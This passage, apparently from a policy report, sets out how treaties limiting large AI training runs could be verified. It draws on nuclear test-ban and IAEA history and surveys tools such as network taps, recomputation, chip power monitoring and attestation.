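At first the Western governments wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviet government wanted the number of inspections to be decided politically. In February 1960 the United States moved towards the Soviet view, proposing to accept a yearly quota of inspections and to ban underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. The quota would cover about 30 per cent of unidentified events, or roughly twenty inspections in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government later offered three inspections a year, withdrew the offer in November 1961, and in December 1962 offered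 two or three again.

By then the American figure had fallen too. Better records showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not the 100 estimated earlier. American experts now expected only 10 to 15 events above that magnitude to remain unidentified each year. Washington reduced its minimum from twelve inspections to between eight and ten, and then to seven in February 1963.

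A simple calculation shows the difference between three and seven inspections. Suppose the Soviet Union hides one test among 10 to 15 unidentified events, and the Americans choose at random which events to inspect. Three inspections would give them a 20 to 30 per cent chance of visiting the right site, and seven would give them a 47 to 70 per cent chance. The Americans expected to do better by using intelligence to choose the sites, though they would do worse with small tests, which resemble a much larger number of small earthquakes. Fisk's successors could calculate such odds, but they could not calculate what odds would be enough to deter Khrushchev or satisfy the Senate.

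Americans with access to the same seismology disagreed about how many inspections a year a treaty needed. Representative Craig Hosmer, who led the Republican opposition, wanted to return to the terms of 1958, apparently meaning twenty inspections. William Foster, the director of the US arms control agency, defended eight to ten and then seven, partly because a state has to save one or two inspections for the end of the year to keep deterring cheating. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara would reportedly have settled for six. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, thought five would be enough. Senator Hubert Humphrey, judging the likely vote more than the seismology, told other delegations that the Senate would not ratify a treaty with three.

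The two sides also misunderstood each other. In October 1962 Wiesner, a scientist trying to restart stalled talks, privately told Fedorov that if Moscow accepted a small number of inspections, he was confident Washington could reduce its own figure, though only his president could make that concession. By the American account, the negotiator Arthur Dean mentioned eight to ten inspections to a Soviet diplomat soon afterwards. Khrushchev understood from these conversations that three would be enough, and by his own account persuaded his Council of Ministers on that basis. When the Americans then asked for more, he felt betrayed.

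The four inspections were only part of the reason the treaty failed. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss how inspections would work until the Americans accepted their number, and the Americans wouldn't accept a number until they knew how inspections would work. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the real disagreement was much wider. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. It contained no international verification, and each state relied on its own means of detection.

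### How far the evidence settles the question

Nancy Gallagher's history *The Politics of Verification* generalises from such disputes. In Daley's summary of her argument, political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, so the capability of the instruments does not by itself determine what counts as adequate verification. Political actors can also exploit genuine uncertainty against their opponents. Both sides of the test ban debate could cite real physics. Opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat with a large cavity, while supporters stressed how hard the cavity would be to build and hide.

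Daley expects the same contest over a limit on training compute. He warns that it will favor whoever can present every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement is unverifiable. Some of these objections will expose real defects, and others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

Some standards are still better than others. Daley himself points out that instruments have detection limits, that evasion has costs and that false alarms have measurable rates. The test-ban record supports him. The 110 stations that the Soviet delegation proposed could not have reliably identified 1-kiloton explosions, whatever politicians decided. The United States also demanded fewer inspections as the estimated number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions fell, which suggests that evidence influenced the politics, if slowly.

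The technical limits were also uncertain. After Hardtack II, the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the true number was clearly about zero. Romney's error made a comprehensive ban look much harder to verify than it was. Ministers who receive only a best estimate can't tell a firm limit from a provisional one, so engineers also have to tell them the range of uncertainty and which experiment is most likely to narrow it.

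Fisk's proposal, which Fedorov rejected, was probably the best division of labour in the episode. Engineers would describe several systems, including what each detects, misses and costs, and governments would choose one. Governments would then know which risk they had accepted and have a standard to return to when the data changed.

### Nitze's test and the IAEA's numbers

In 1962 Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, headed a panel that assessed the detection system in a new Western draft treaty. Richards and Zavales report that the panel estimated the system could detect explosions down to 1.5 to 3 kilotons in tuff, a volcanic rock, but only down to 10 to 20 kilotons in loose sediment. Nitze added that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapons development below these limits. This point mattered as much as the estimate, because a minister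 needs to know what a cheat could gain from explosions the system would miss.

In 1988 Nitze, then an adviser on arms control, gave the Senate a general test of effective verification in connection with a treaty to eliminate American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. By his test, verification is effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Violations too small to matter militarily can therefore go undetected, and how early the others must be detected depends on how long a response takes. A state that needs six months to rebuild a missile force needs earlier warning than one that can do it in six weeks.

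Nitze's test sets out the questions politicians should answer, but it gives no numerical threshold for "militarily significant." Governments that support a treaty can also call a breach insignificant, while opponents can call the same breach decisive.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has taken the next step and put numbers on such words. It checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The standard safeguards agreement, drawn up in the early 1970s, commits it to the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities, without saying how much is significant or how soon is timely. For planning, the IAEA uses these figures:

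- A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is roughly what a state might need for a first bomb, with an allowance for losses in processing.
- The time allowed for detection is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The differences reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts.
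- For the most sensitive material, planners have commonly aimed at a detection probability of 90 per cent.

The agency now adapts its inspections to what it knows about each state as a whole, but it still measures against these quantities. The quantities reflect both physics and policy. Physicists can estimate how much plutonium a bomb needs, and critics have long argued that 8 kg is too high because a skilled designer could use less. Making one bomb's worth the unit is a political decision, because a first bomb would transform the position of a state that has none but would hardly matter to a state with thousands. The time limits are also a compromise, since a state might turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, well within the month allowed.

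Measurement error also limits what the IAEA can detect. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. Its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that inspectors want to be able to detect. Setting a target of 8 kg doesn't make the measurements more accurate, so the inspectors have to balance the accounts more often, add cameras and seals, or tell governments that accounting alone will not meet the target.

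### A detection target for the example rule

No treaty has set such figures for AI, so researchers have had to choose their own. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their study to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so that verification does not intrude on smaller activities. This limit is sensible, but it is also a judgement about which activities a government can accept not detecting. Harack and colleagues treat how certain the verifier must be as one of the political choices.

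We can start with the example rule's time limit. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second averages less than that during a training run, because it spends time waiting for data from other chips. Suppose it averages 40 per cent of its top speed. It then performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

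If the two governments want a warning by the half-way point of the run, it has to arrive within about 14 days of the start. If the secretariat needs five days to check a discrepancy and another two to report it to the other government, it has about a week to collect the data and notice the discrepancy. Daley calls it "information, not a warning" when a system finds the run after someone has trained and copied the model.

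The 14-day figure depends heavily on the assumption that the cheat trains at 40 per cent of full speed. At 60 per cent, the run takes 19 days and reaches its half-way point before day 10. A cautious verifier might assume full speed, which leaves less than six days. Machine-learning engineers should also tell ministers that stopping a run half-way does not remove half the danger. The cheat keeps a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which may be nearly as capable as the finished one, and can resume training later from a saved copy.

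The next number is the probability of detection. Suppose inspectors know of all the AI chips in a country and choose some at random, then check from each chip's records whether it took part in an undeclared run. If a fraction f of the chips took part, each choice has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an innocent chip. The probability that all n choices do so is (1 − f)^n, so

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

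If the country has a million chips and the hidden run uses 100,000 of them, or 10 per cent, inspectors need 22 checks for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of those chips. If the run uses only 10,000 chips, or 1 per cent, they need 230. Those figures assume that a check always identifies a chip used in the run. If it does so only half the time, for example because the host has altered some records, the chance of finding one on each check falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and inspectors need 460 checks.

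A cheat can therefore make each check less likely to succeed by using fewer chips, but then the run takes longer. With 10,000 chips it would last 290 days and reach its half-way point after about 145. Inspectors who made 22 fresh random checks every two weeks would have made about 220 by then, giving them an 89 per cent chance of detecting the run. The same routine works about equally well against fast and slow runs, as long as the checks are independent and the records have not been falsified.

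The formula also assumes that the host can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose or move the work away before they look. It covers only chips on the list. Engineers would have to report separately the chance of finding a hidden site. That estimate would probably rest on intelligence and supply-chain records and have much wider error bars.

Whether a 90 per cent chance of detection is enough depends on what a government stands to gain and lose by cheating. Suppose it gains G from an undetected run and loses L if the other side catches it. If it simply weighs the two, cheating stops paying when the probability of detection exceeds G / (G + L). That threshold is 50 per cent if the gain and the loss are equal, and 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the loss. Dulles and Eisenhower's science advisers reasoned along these lines in 1958 when they accepted that a system could deter cheating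 without being perfect. But a government that expects a secret model to give it a lasting lead would put G very high, so even 90 per cent might not deter it. Raising the probability to 99 per cent at f = 1 per cent takes 459 checks instead of 230. Heavier penalties, which are for politicians to set, would also strengthen deterrence by raising L.

The table marks which numbers in the example are political and which are technical. It leaves out the acceptable rate of false alarms, which the parties would also have to set.

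| Number | Value in the example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Size of run that a state must declare | 10^26 operations | Political |
| Top speed of a chip | 10^15 operations a second | Technical (assumed) |
| Average share of that speed | 40% | Technical (assumed) |
| Work in one run | 2.9 million chip-days | Technical (calculated) |
| Fastest run the system must catch in time | One on 100,000 chips | Political, with advice on what is feasible |
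| Latest useful warning | Half-way through the run | Political |
| Time for detection | About 14 days | Technical (calculated) |
| Detection probability | 90% | Political |
| Share of chips misused | 10% or 1% | Technical (calculated from the run's size and the chip count) |
| Success rate of one check on a guilty chip | 100% or 50% | Technical (engineers must measure it) |
| Checks needed | 22, 230 or 460 | Technical (calculated) |

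Engineers can recalculate when a technical number changes, but they can't change a political number to get an acceptable result. Suppose trials show that the secretariat needs 20 days to detect and report a run, not 14. If the engineers simply wrote 20 days into the specification, the warning for a run on 100,000 chips would come more than two-thirds of the way through instead of half-way. Ministers could accept the later warning or pay for faster checks. They could also limit each job to about 72,000 chips, which would stretch the run to 40 days and make day 20 the half-way point, provided that inspectors could enforce the limit.

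## Building the tools that measure compliance

Under the example rule, engineers would have to build a system with a 90 per cent chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10^26 operations within about 14 days. Nobody has yet shown that any one instrument can do this. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six layers of verification, each a largely independent way to check whether a state is following rules on large-scale AI. Three layers consist of equipment and three depend on people.

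| Layer | What it observes | Readiness in 2025 | Cost and set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Code and data on the chip itself | Leading chips have early versions, which a state could probably defeat | May require new chips; replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, servers or sites | Devices and methods of analysis still under development | Simpler taps fit existing sites; the strongest need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
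| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Some problems of analysis unsolved | One sensor per chip, so millions of them, or one per rack with larger errors |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Ready, with precedents in other fields | Fairly cheap, possible at short notice |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts and the declarations | Ready, with precedents in other fields | Fairly cheap, possible at short notice |
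| National intelligence | What agents, intercepts and hacking reveal | Already in use | A state can act without the host's help |

A verifier could start with reports from employees. Building a frontier model takes hundreds of people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host regularly send employees to a nearby office that the verifier controls, so that a visit doesn't reveal who reported something. But a government could confine a secret training run to a small, loyal group, and it may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

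Equipment takes longer to develop. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. Early funding was small, with Baker and colleagues counting $4.1 million in grants for these processors in 2024. Most of the technical problems on their list had received little or no attention by early 2025.

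Several imperfect layers can add up to a good system. If three layers each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden run, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5 per cent. In practice they won't be fully independent, since a loyal team would defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes. A cheat could also describe a declared job falsely, run an undeclared job at a known site, or use a hidden site, where taps and sensors are no help. Cheats will look for the easiest of these routes, so the whole system is only about as good as its defence against that one.

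### From declaration to recomputation

Inspectors can check what a known data centre did by comparing the host's declaration with a record that the host could not have changed afterwards, and then rerunning some of the computations. The procedure has five steps.

1. The host declares each job and keeps the details on its own premises: the code, the model, the inputs and outputs, and any random numbers the job used.
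2. Network taps, which are devices on the data cables, read the traffic and compute a hash of each portion. A hash is a short string of fixed length that works like a fingerprint. Changing one character of the data produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the data. The verifier receives only the hashes and notes when each one arrived.
3. The secretariat picks some hashes at random. The host sends the data behind them to a secured cluster, a small group of computers that hashes the data again to confirm that it is the original.
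4. The cluster repeats the work. To check a model's answers, it runs the same model on the same inputs. To check training, it starts from one saved copy of the half-trained model and tests whether the declared code and data lead to the next saved copy.
5. The cluster compares its results with the host's and flags any difference larger than an agreed tolerance. Only the finding leaves the cluster, for example a pass or a fail.

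Both sides have to trust the secured cluster, so Baker and colleagues divide control of it between the verifier and the host. The verifier supplies and operates the computers so that the host can't rig the result. The host watches the operators and controls everything that leaves the room, which stops the verifier from taking the model.

A matching result does not quite prove that the host did the work, because the host might have constructed records that recompute correctly without carrying out the training they describe. Baker and colleagues list further tests to detect this, such as checking that training began from verifiably random numbers and that each saved copy has memorised the data it was trained on most recently. Researchers have tried these tests in only a few experiments, and no theory yet guarantees that they are enough.

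*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many records the secretariat would have to check. If the host has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the site handles, so a small cluster can audit a very large site.

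But detecting rare breaches takes many more checks. A one-terabyte model is only about 0.003 per cent of what a single 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in a month. If each hash covers the same amount of data, the secretariat would need about 75,000 checks for a 90 per cent chance of sampling part of that transfer. Engineers can't choose the sample size until someone tells them the smallest transfer the checks must detect.

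### A gateway that neither side has to trust

A tap that reads all of a data centre's traffic could also be used to spy, and a host that controls the tap could let secrets through unrecorded. Cankaya and colleagues try to solve both problems with a gateway between the site's internal network and the outside world. They assume that each government distrusts any processor the other has supplied.

The gateway sends its hashes to the verifier along an optical fibre. A passive splitter with no processor diverts part of the light to the host. The host can confirm that only hashes are leaving, but it can't change what the verifier receives. The gateway also releases data on a fixed schedule so that neither side can send a message through the timing of the signals.

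Some fields in network traffic can hold arbitrary values, so a host could hide a message in them. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. If one side chose these alone, it could hide messages in them, so both sides help generate the numbers. Each side commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them so that neither side controls the result.

Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but have not yet tested it in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They point out that other engineers have built similar filters that run at full speed. They expect the main cost of a demonstration device to be a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less.

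A gateway also monitors only the data that crosses the site's boundary. A host could secretly train a model and use it inside the building, for example to do AI research, while very little unusual data left the site. To detect this, engineers would need taps between the machines inside. Baker and colleagues calculate that traffic between servers, at roughly 100 gigabytes a second, would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The taps would therefore have to sample the data or process it immediately. Traffic between individual chips is about ten times faster and runs through proprietary connections, which manufacturers would have to redesign.

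### Why an honest host can fail an exact match

Recomputation is harder because AI chips can give different answers to the same sum. They round their results, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the second 4, and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they divide long sums among many small processors and may add the parts in a different order each time.

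The differences are tiny, but a language model can magnify them. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one using a random number. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in a late decimal place can change the choice, and the rest of the text may then differ.

Inspectors can allow for this noise statistically, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do so. The first compares tokens. To detect a wrongly configured model reliably, it needs the host's random numbers and a batch of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, and it checks the batch as a whole rather than each answer. The second compares values from inside the model and can detect subtle changes from as little as one token.

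Any tolerance lets the host choose among slightly different answers that would all pass, and hide information in the choice. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that existing methods leave about 0.1 bits of freedom per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could in the worst case leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The researchers consider this by far the largest remaining leak through their gateway.

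The better solution is to remove the noise. Baker and colleagues think that exact recomputation of a finished model's answers is feasible if the host records its random numbers, repeats whole batches of requests and uses whole-number arithmetic, in which sums need no rounding. Cankaya and colleagues say that many systems already give identical results on the same hardware with the same software and batch size. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software meant to keep results identical across batches with little loss of speed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) is also about exact recomputation. Training is harder to repeat exactly, though in some experiments the noise was small compared with the signs of cheating.

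Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which followed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was still building the system when it wrote this account. The account gives no error rates, so a minister could not learn from it how often the system would miss a false declaration or wrongly flag an honest host. A second company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed of H100 servers for similar mechanisms.

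### Reading the power supply

The current that an AI chip draws depends on what it is doing, and some operations, such as each adjustment to a model's internal numbers during training, produce a recognisable pattern. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces of the current drawn by one H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training from the use of finished models and from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

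*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a classifier on training disguised in four ways. A version of the classifier hardened against disguises still caught at least 99 per cent of the training for three of them. For the fourth, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, but a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

A verifier could save the cost of sensors by using the readings chips already provide about themselves. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari did this for nine types of chip and reached 98 per cent accuracy. But the host controls the software that passes on the readings, and could falsify them or replay old ones. With an external sensor, the verifier doesn't have to trust that software, but must still make sure nobody tampers with the sensor.

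Kimpson tried a different method in November 2026, using an H200 hosted by Amodo. Kimpson recorded the current during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, instead of training a classifier on examples of forbidden work. The method caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows of training. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

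These are the most encouraging error rates so far, but they come from one chip and a very small model, and the simulated cheat did not adapt its disguises to the detector. The single false alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but at one per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Even one per chip per year would mean 27 a day. Since a run of 10^26 operations needs thousands of chips for weeks, the secretariat could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raise them together. It would still need a way to investigate, because a harmless software update could set off every monitor at once.

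Kimpson's method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left one permitted activity out of the recording, the monitor raised almost constant alarms during that activity, which exposed the omission. But when the recording contained some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarms during permitted work. A verifier can test for this by occasionally running known training on the chip, but the test does not expose every corrupted recording. The verifier therefore needs to supervise what the chip does during the recording.

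Power meters can also help inspectors account for a site's computing. They work out how long the declared jobs should have taken and compare this with the chip-hours the meters show:

expected chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × share of top speed achieved)

A job of 10^25 operations should take about 6.9 million chip-hours on chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second and average 40 per cent of that speed. An honest host whose software reaches only 30 per cent would need 9.3 million, and a verifier who assumed 40 per cent would see a quarter of those hours as unexplained. Baker and colleagues report that the percentage of full speed achieved can range from below 1 to around 90, depending on the work and the equipment. They suggest that the verifier could help an inefficient host improve its software, though this would mean giving technical help to a rival.

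The uncertainty is most serious when the accounts cover a whole country. A country with a million chips has almost 8.8 billion chip-hours a year. A hidden run of 10^26 operations at 40 per cent of the chips' top speed would use 69 million chip-hours, or 0.8 per cent of the total. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, its engineers saw the training speed vary by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day alone. Accounts with errors of that size could not rule out a slow hidden run, just as the IAEA's accounts cannot rule out the loss of 8 kg of plutonium from a large plant. They would be better at detecting a fast run on 100,000 chips, which would use a tenth of the country's capacity while it lasted.

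### Erased memory and signed reports

Inspectors sometimes need to confirm that data has been erased from a chip. If a site promises to stop training, for example, a half-trained model left in memory would make it easy to resume. An ordinary delete command is weak evidence, because the host's own software carries it out and reports the result. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a protected mode on Nvidia's chips in which a security processor overwrites memory in response to signed commands, but a verifier who relies on this has to trust the chip.

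Baker and colleagues suggest a test from outside, in which the verifier sends enough random data to fill the chip's memory and then asks for it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a chip that returns all of it had no room for a hidden model. If the host had reserved a tenth of the memory, it would be missing a tenth of the data, and 44 requests for randomly chosen blocks would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing this. The verifier has to know the chip's true memory size and make sure that no other machine stores the data during the test. Amodo is also working on memory wipes but has not described any results.

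With attestation, the chip reports what it has run and signs the report with a secret key it holds. This could give the verifier the most detailed view of the work, since the chip has direct access to the code and data. To stop the host from deleting an inconvenient report, the chip could count the reports it signs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that such records need memory that survives a loss of power and resists alteration.

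Limited versions of these tools already work between parties that cooperate. The UK AI Security Institute has used protected chips in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. States that expect each other to cheat need much stronger security. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classes attestation on AI chips as needing research and development before governments can rely on it.

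Attestation also requires the verifier to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed the report. Washington would have to believe reports from chips that Huawei designed, and Beijing would have to let American-designed chips report from inside its data centres and trust that they sent nothing else.

### What engineers need from negotiators

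Engineers cannot finish these designs until negotiators decide whose chips each side will trust. Recomputation works best on the same kind of chip as the original work, because other chips may round differently. A Chinese-run cluster that checked American sites would need recent American chips, whose export Washington has restricted. An American-run cluster that checked Chinese sites would need Chinese chips, which might contain hidden functions. Either side could instead imitate the other's chips in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for very small samples. Engineers can explain these options, but only the governments can decide to relax an export rule or accept a foreign chip.

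Negotiators also have to decide whether inspectors may add devices to existing sites. If so, engineers can concentrate on taps and sensors that fit today's equipment, and the governments have to agree on who installs them and who pays if a device interrupts the work. If not, engineers have to build the tools into new chips or new sites, and the agreement will cover existing ones poorly for years.

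Designing these tools also means deciding what information may leave the facility. If engineers limited the output to hashes and a pass-or-fail result, inspectors would have little information to investigate a failed check. Technical details can involve the same tradeoff. DiFR, for example, catches more when it compares internal values instead of tokens, but the host then has to supply data from inside its model. A designer who makes this choice alone is deciding how much a state must reveal.

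The host must also keep the underlying data long enough for someone to check it. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage adds only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model. But the records may include patients' medical details or a government's classified questions, and companies may have promised customers not to keep them. Negotiators could set a retention period of a few days, but the secretariat would then have to choose its samples within that time.

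Finally, engineers need to know which claims to make verifiable first. Amodo gives three examples: certain chips only run finished models, a company is using a particular model that has passed its tests, and a training run follows agreed code and data. It asks companies and governments to set these priorities because some tools can help verify several claims and others only one. Power sensors could help verify the first claim but would not identify the model in the second. Inspectors could use recomputation for that. Under the example rule, the most urgent claim would be that no undeclared large run took place, which is not on Amodo's list.

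### Exchanging access for technology

Because access can often substitute for a missing tool, Scher and Thiergart expected that governments with enough political will could verify many kinds of agreement soon. Using access instead of waiting for the tool saves time, but the host has to reveal more.

If the host admits inspectors to count its chips now, the verifier gets evidence of where the chips are years before they can securely report their own location. But inspectors learn the exact site and see some of what is inside, whereas a chip might report only its approximate position.

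The same exchange works for power readings. A verifier with no access to the host's chips has to train a classifier on its own, anticipate how a host might disguise training, and hope the classifier works on other hardware. If the host lets inspectors record its permitted work, they can use Kimpson's method, which does not require examples of every disguise.

Giving inspectors access replaces some tools better than others. An inspector beside a rack can count chips and examine seals but can't see what the chips are computing. Without recomputation or attestation, the inspector would have to read the code and follow the job as it runs to find out, and few companies would let a rival state's representative do that.

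## Testing the tools with the other side

In Kimpson's test, the power monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training. An official in Washington or Beijing would still have reason to doubt the monitor, because Kimpson chose the chip, the permitted work and the disguises. Engineers mostly test a device against the attacks they can think of, and a rival's engineers may think of others. The rival also has to consider whether the builder deliberately left a weakness in the device.

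To convince both sides, a test has to establish how often the device detects a breach, how often it raises a false alarm, what secrets it leaks, and whether anyone can tamper with it unnoticed. Testers can estimate the detection rate by counting how many breaches the device catches. A device that misses 10 per cent of breaches has less than a 5 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row, so 29 independent trials without a miss are reasonable evidence of a detection rate of at least 90 per cent. Similar evidence for a rate of at least 99 per cent requires 299 trials without a miss. By the same reasoning, Kimpson's 188 successes suggest a miss rate below about 1.6 per cent, though only for training like that in the test.

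False alarms take longer to measure because testers have to wait for them. The one false alarm in 8.8 hours is consistent with a true rate between one every hour and a half and one every two weeks. To show that a chip raises fewer than one a year, testers would need about three chip-years without a false alarm, for example 36 chips for a month.

Counting test results is less useful for judging how well a tool resists leaks and tampering. A tool that has withstood a hundred attacks may still fail against an attacker with a better idea or a state's budget, so it matters a great deal who carries out the test attacks.

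### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade about whether one could measure the other's nuclear tests. In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon first proposed 100, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on 150. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) tell this history in *The Politics of Verification*, an article that shares its title with Gallagher's book. They write as critics of later American policy.

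Distant seismic stations could easily detect explosions of that size. The difficulty was working out whether one had released 140 kilotons or 200. Seismologists measured the strength of the waves as a magnitude and converted it into a yield with a formula based on earlier explosions:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the site

The American values of A and B came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and weakens seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lets more of their energy through, so the same explosion looks larger there. American scientists had recognised this kind of error by the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

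Under the treaty, each state would tell the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, which would have let both work out the correction. But they did not have to exchange these data until ratification, and some senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after both states began observing the limit.

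Meanwhile, the US Air Force monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit. Its scientific panel conceded in 1977 that the estimates needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. If the geology makes an explosion look three times as large as it is, a legal 150-kiloton test appears as 450 kilotons. Because magnitudes are logarithmic, half the correction divides that estimate by only 1.7, the square root of three, so the test still appears as 260 kilotons. The panel accepted more false alarms to miss fewer violations. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

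Officials also misread the random error. They described American estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1987 Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators, told Congress that a test measured at 150 might be as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and is as likely to measure above 600. If the errors are independent, two such tests have less than a 1 in 1,600 chance of both passing as legal. With the best estimate of the correction, all the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected of explosions at or below the limit.

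### Two explosions in 1988

President Reagan wanted to replace distant measurement with an American method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and a recorder on the surface measures how quickly the cable shortens. Engineers then estimate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. They need to know the distances precisely, because an error of one metre at a depth of 700 metres changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons when the yield is near 150 kilotons. They also need the host to announce the test and let them drill, so the method can't detect a secret test.

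In 1987 the American and Soviet governments sent senior specialists from their nuclear weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats, who could not agree on verification procedures. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two sides decided to set off one explosion at each country's test site and have both teams measure it. Their foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. At each site, each team estimated the yield by measuring the underground shock wave with its own equipment.

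In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, according to a Washington Post report that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The chief American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, said the test was clearly below the limit, and he may well have been right. The Reagan administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 160 is consistent with any yield from about 123 to 208 kilotons. But American officials had for years cited readings of Soviet tests as evidence of cheating even when they fell within the expected scatter, and they allowed for measurement error when the test was their own.

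The experiment showed only that each side could bring equipment to the other's most secret test site, measure an explosion there and compare results. Two explosions were too few to establish a reliable error rate, and they did not show that CORRTEX was better than seismology. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

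Other scientists could not check this against the experiment because the US government refused to release the Soviet yield data. A Soviet deputy foreign minister said his side had suggested publishing the data. Van der Vink and Paine instead compared four yields from a Soviet journal with signals recorded in Norway. All four agreed to within 30 per cent, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX, though four is a small sample.

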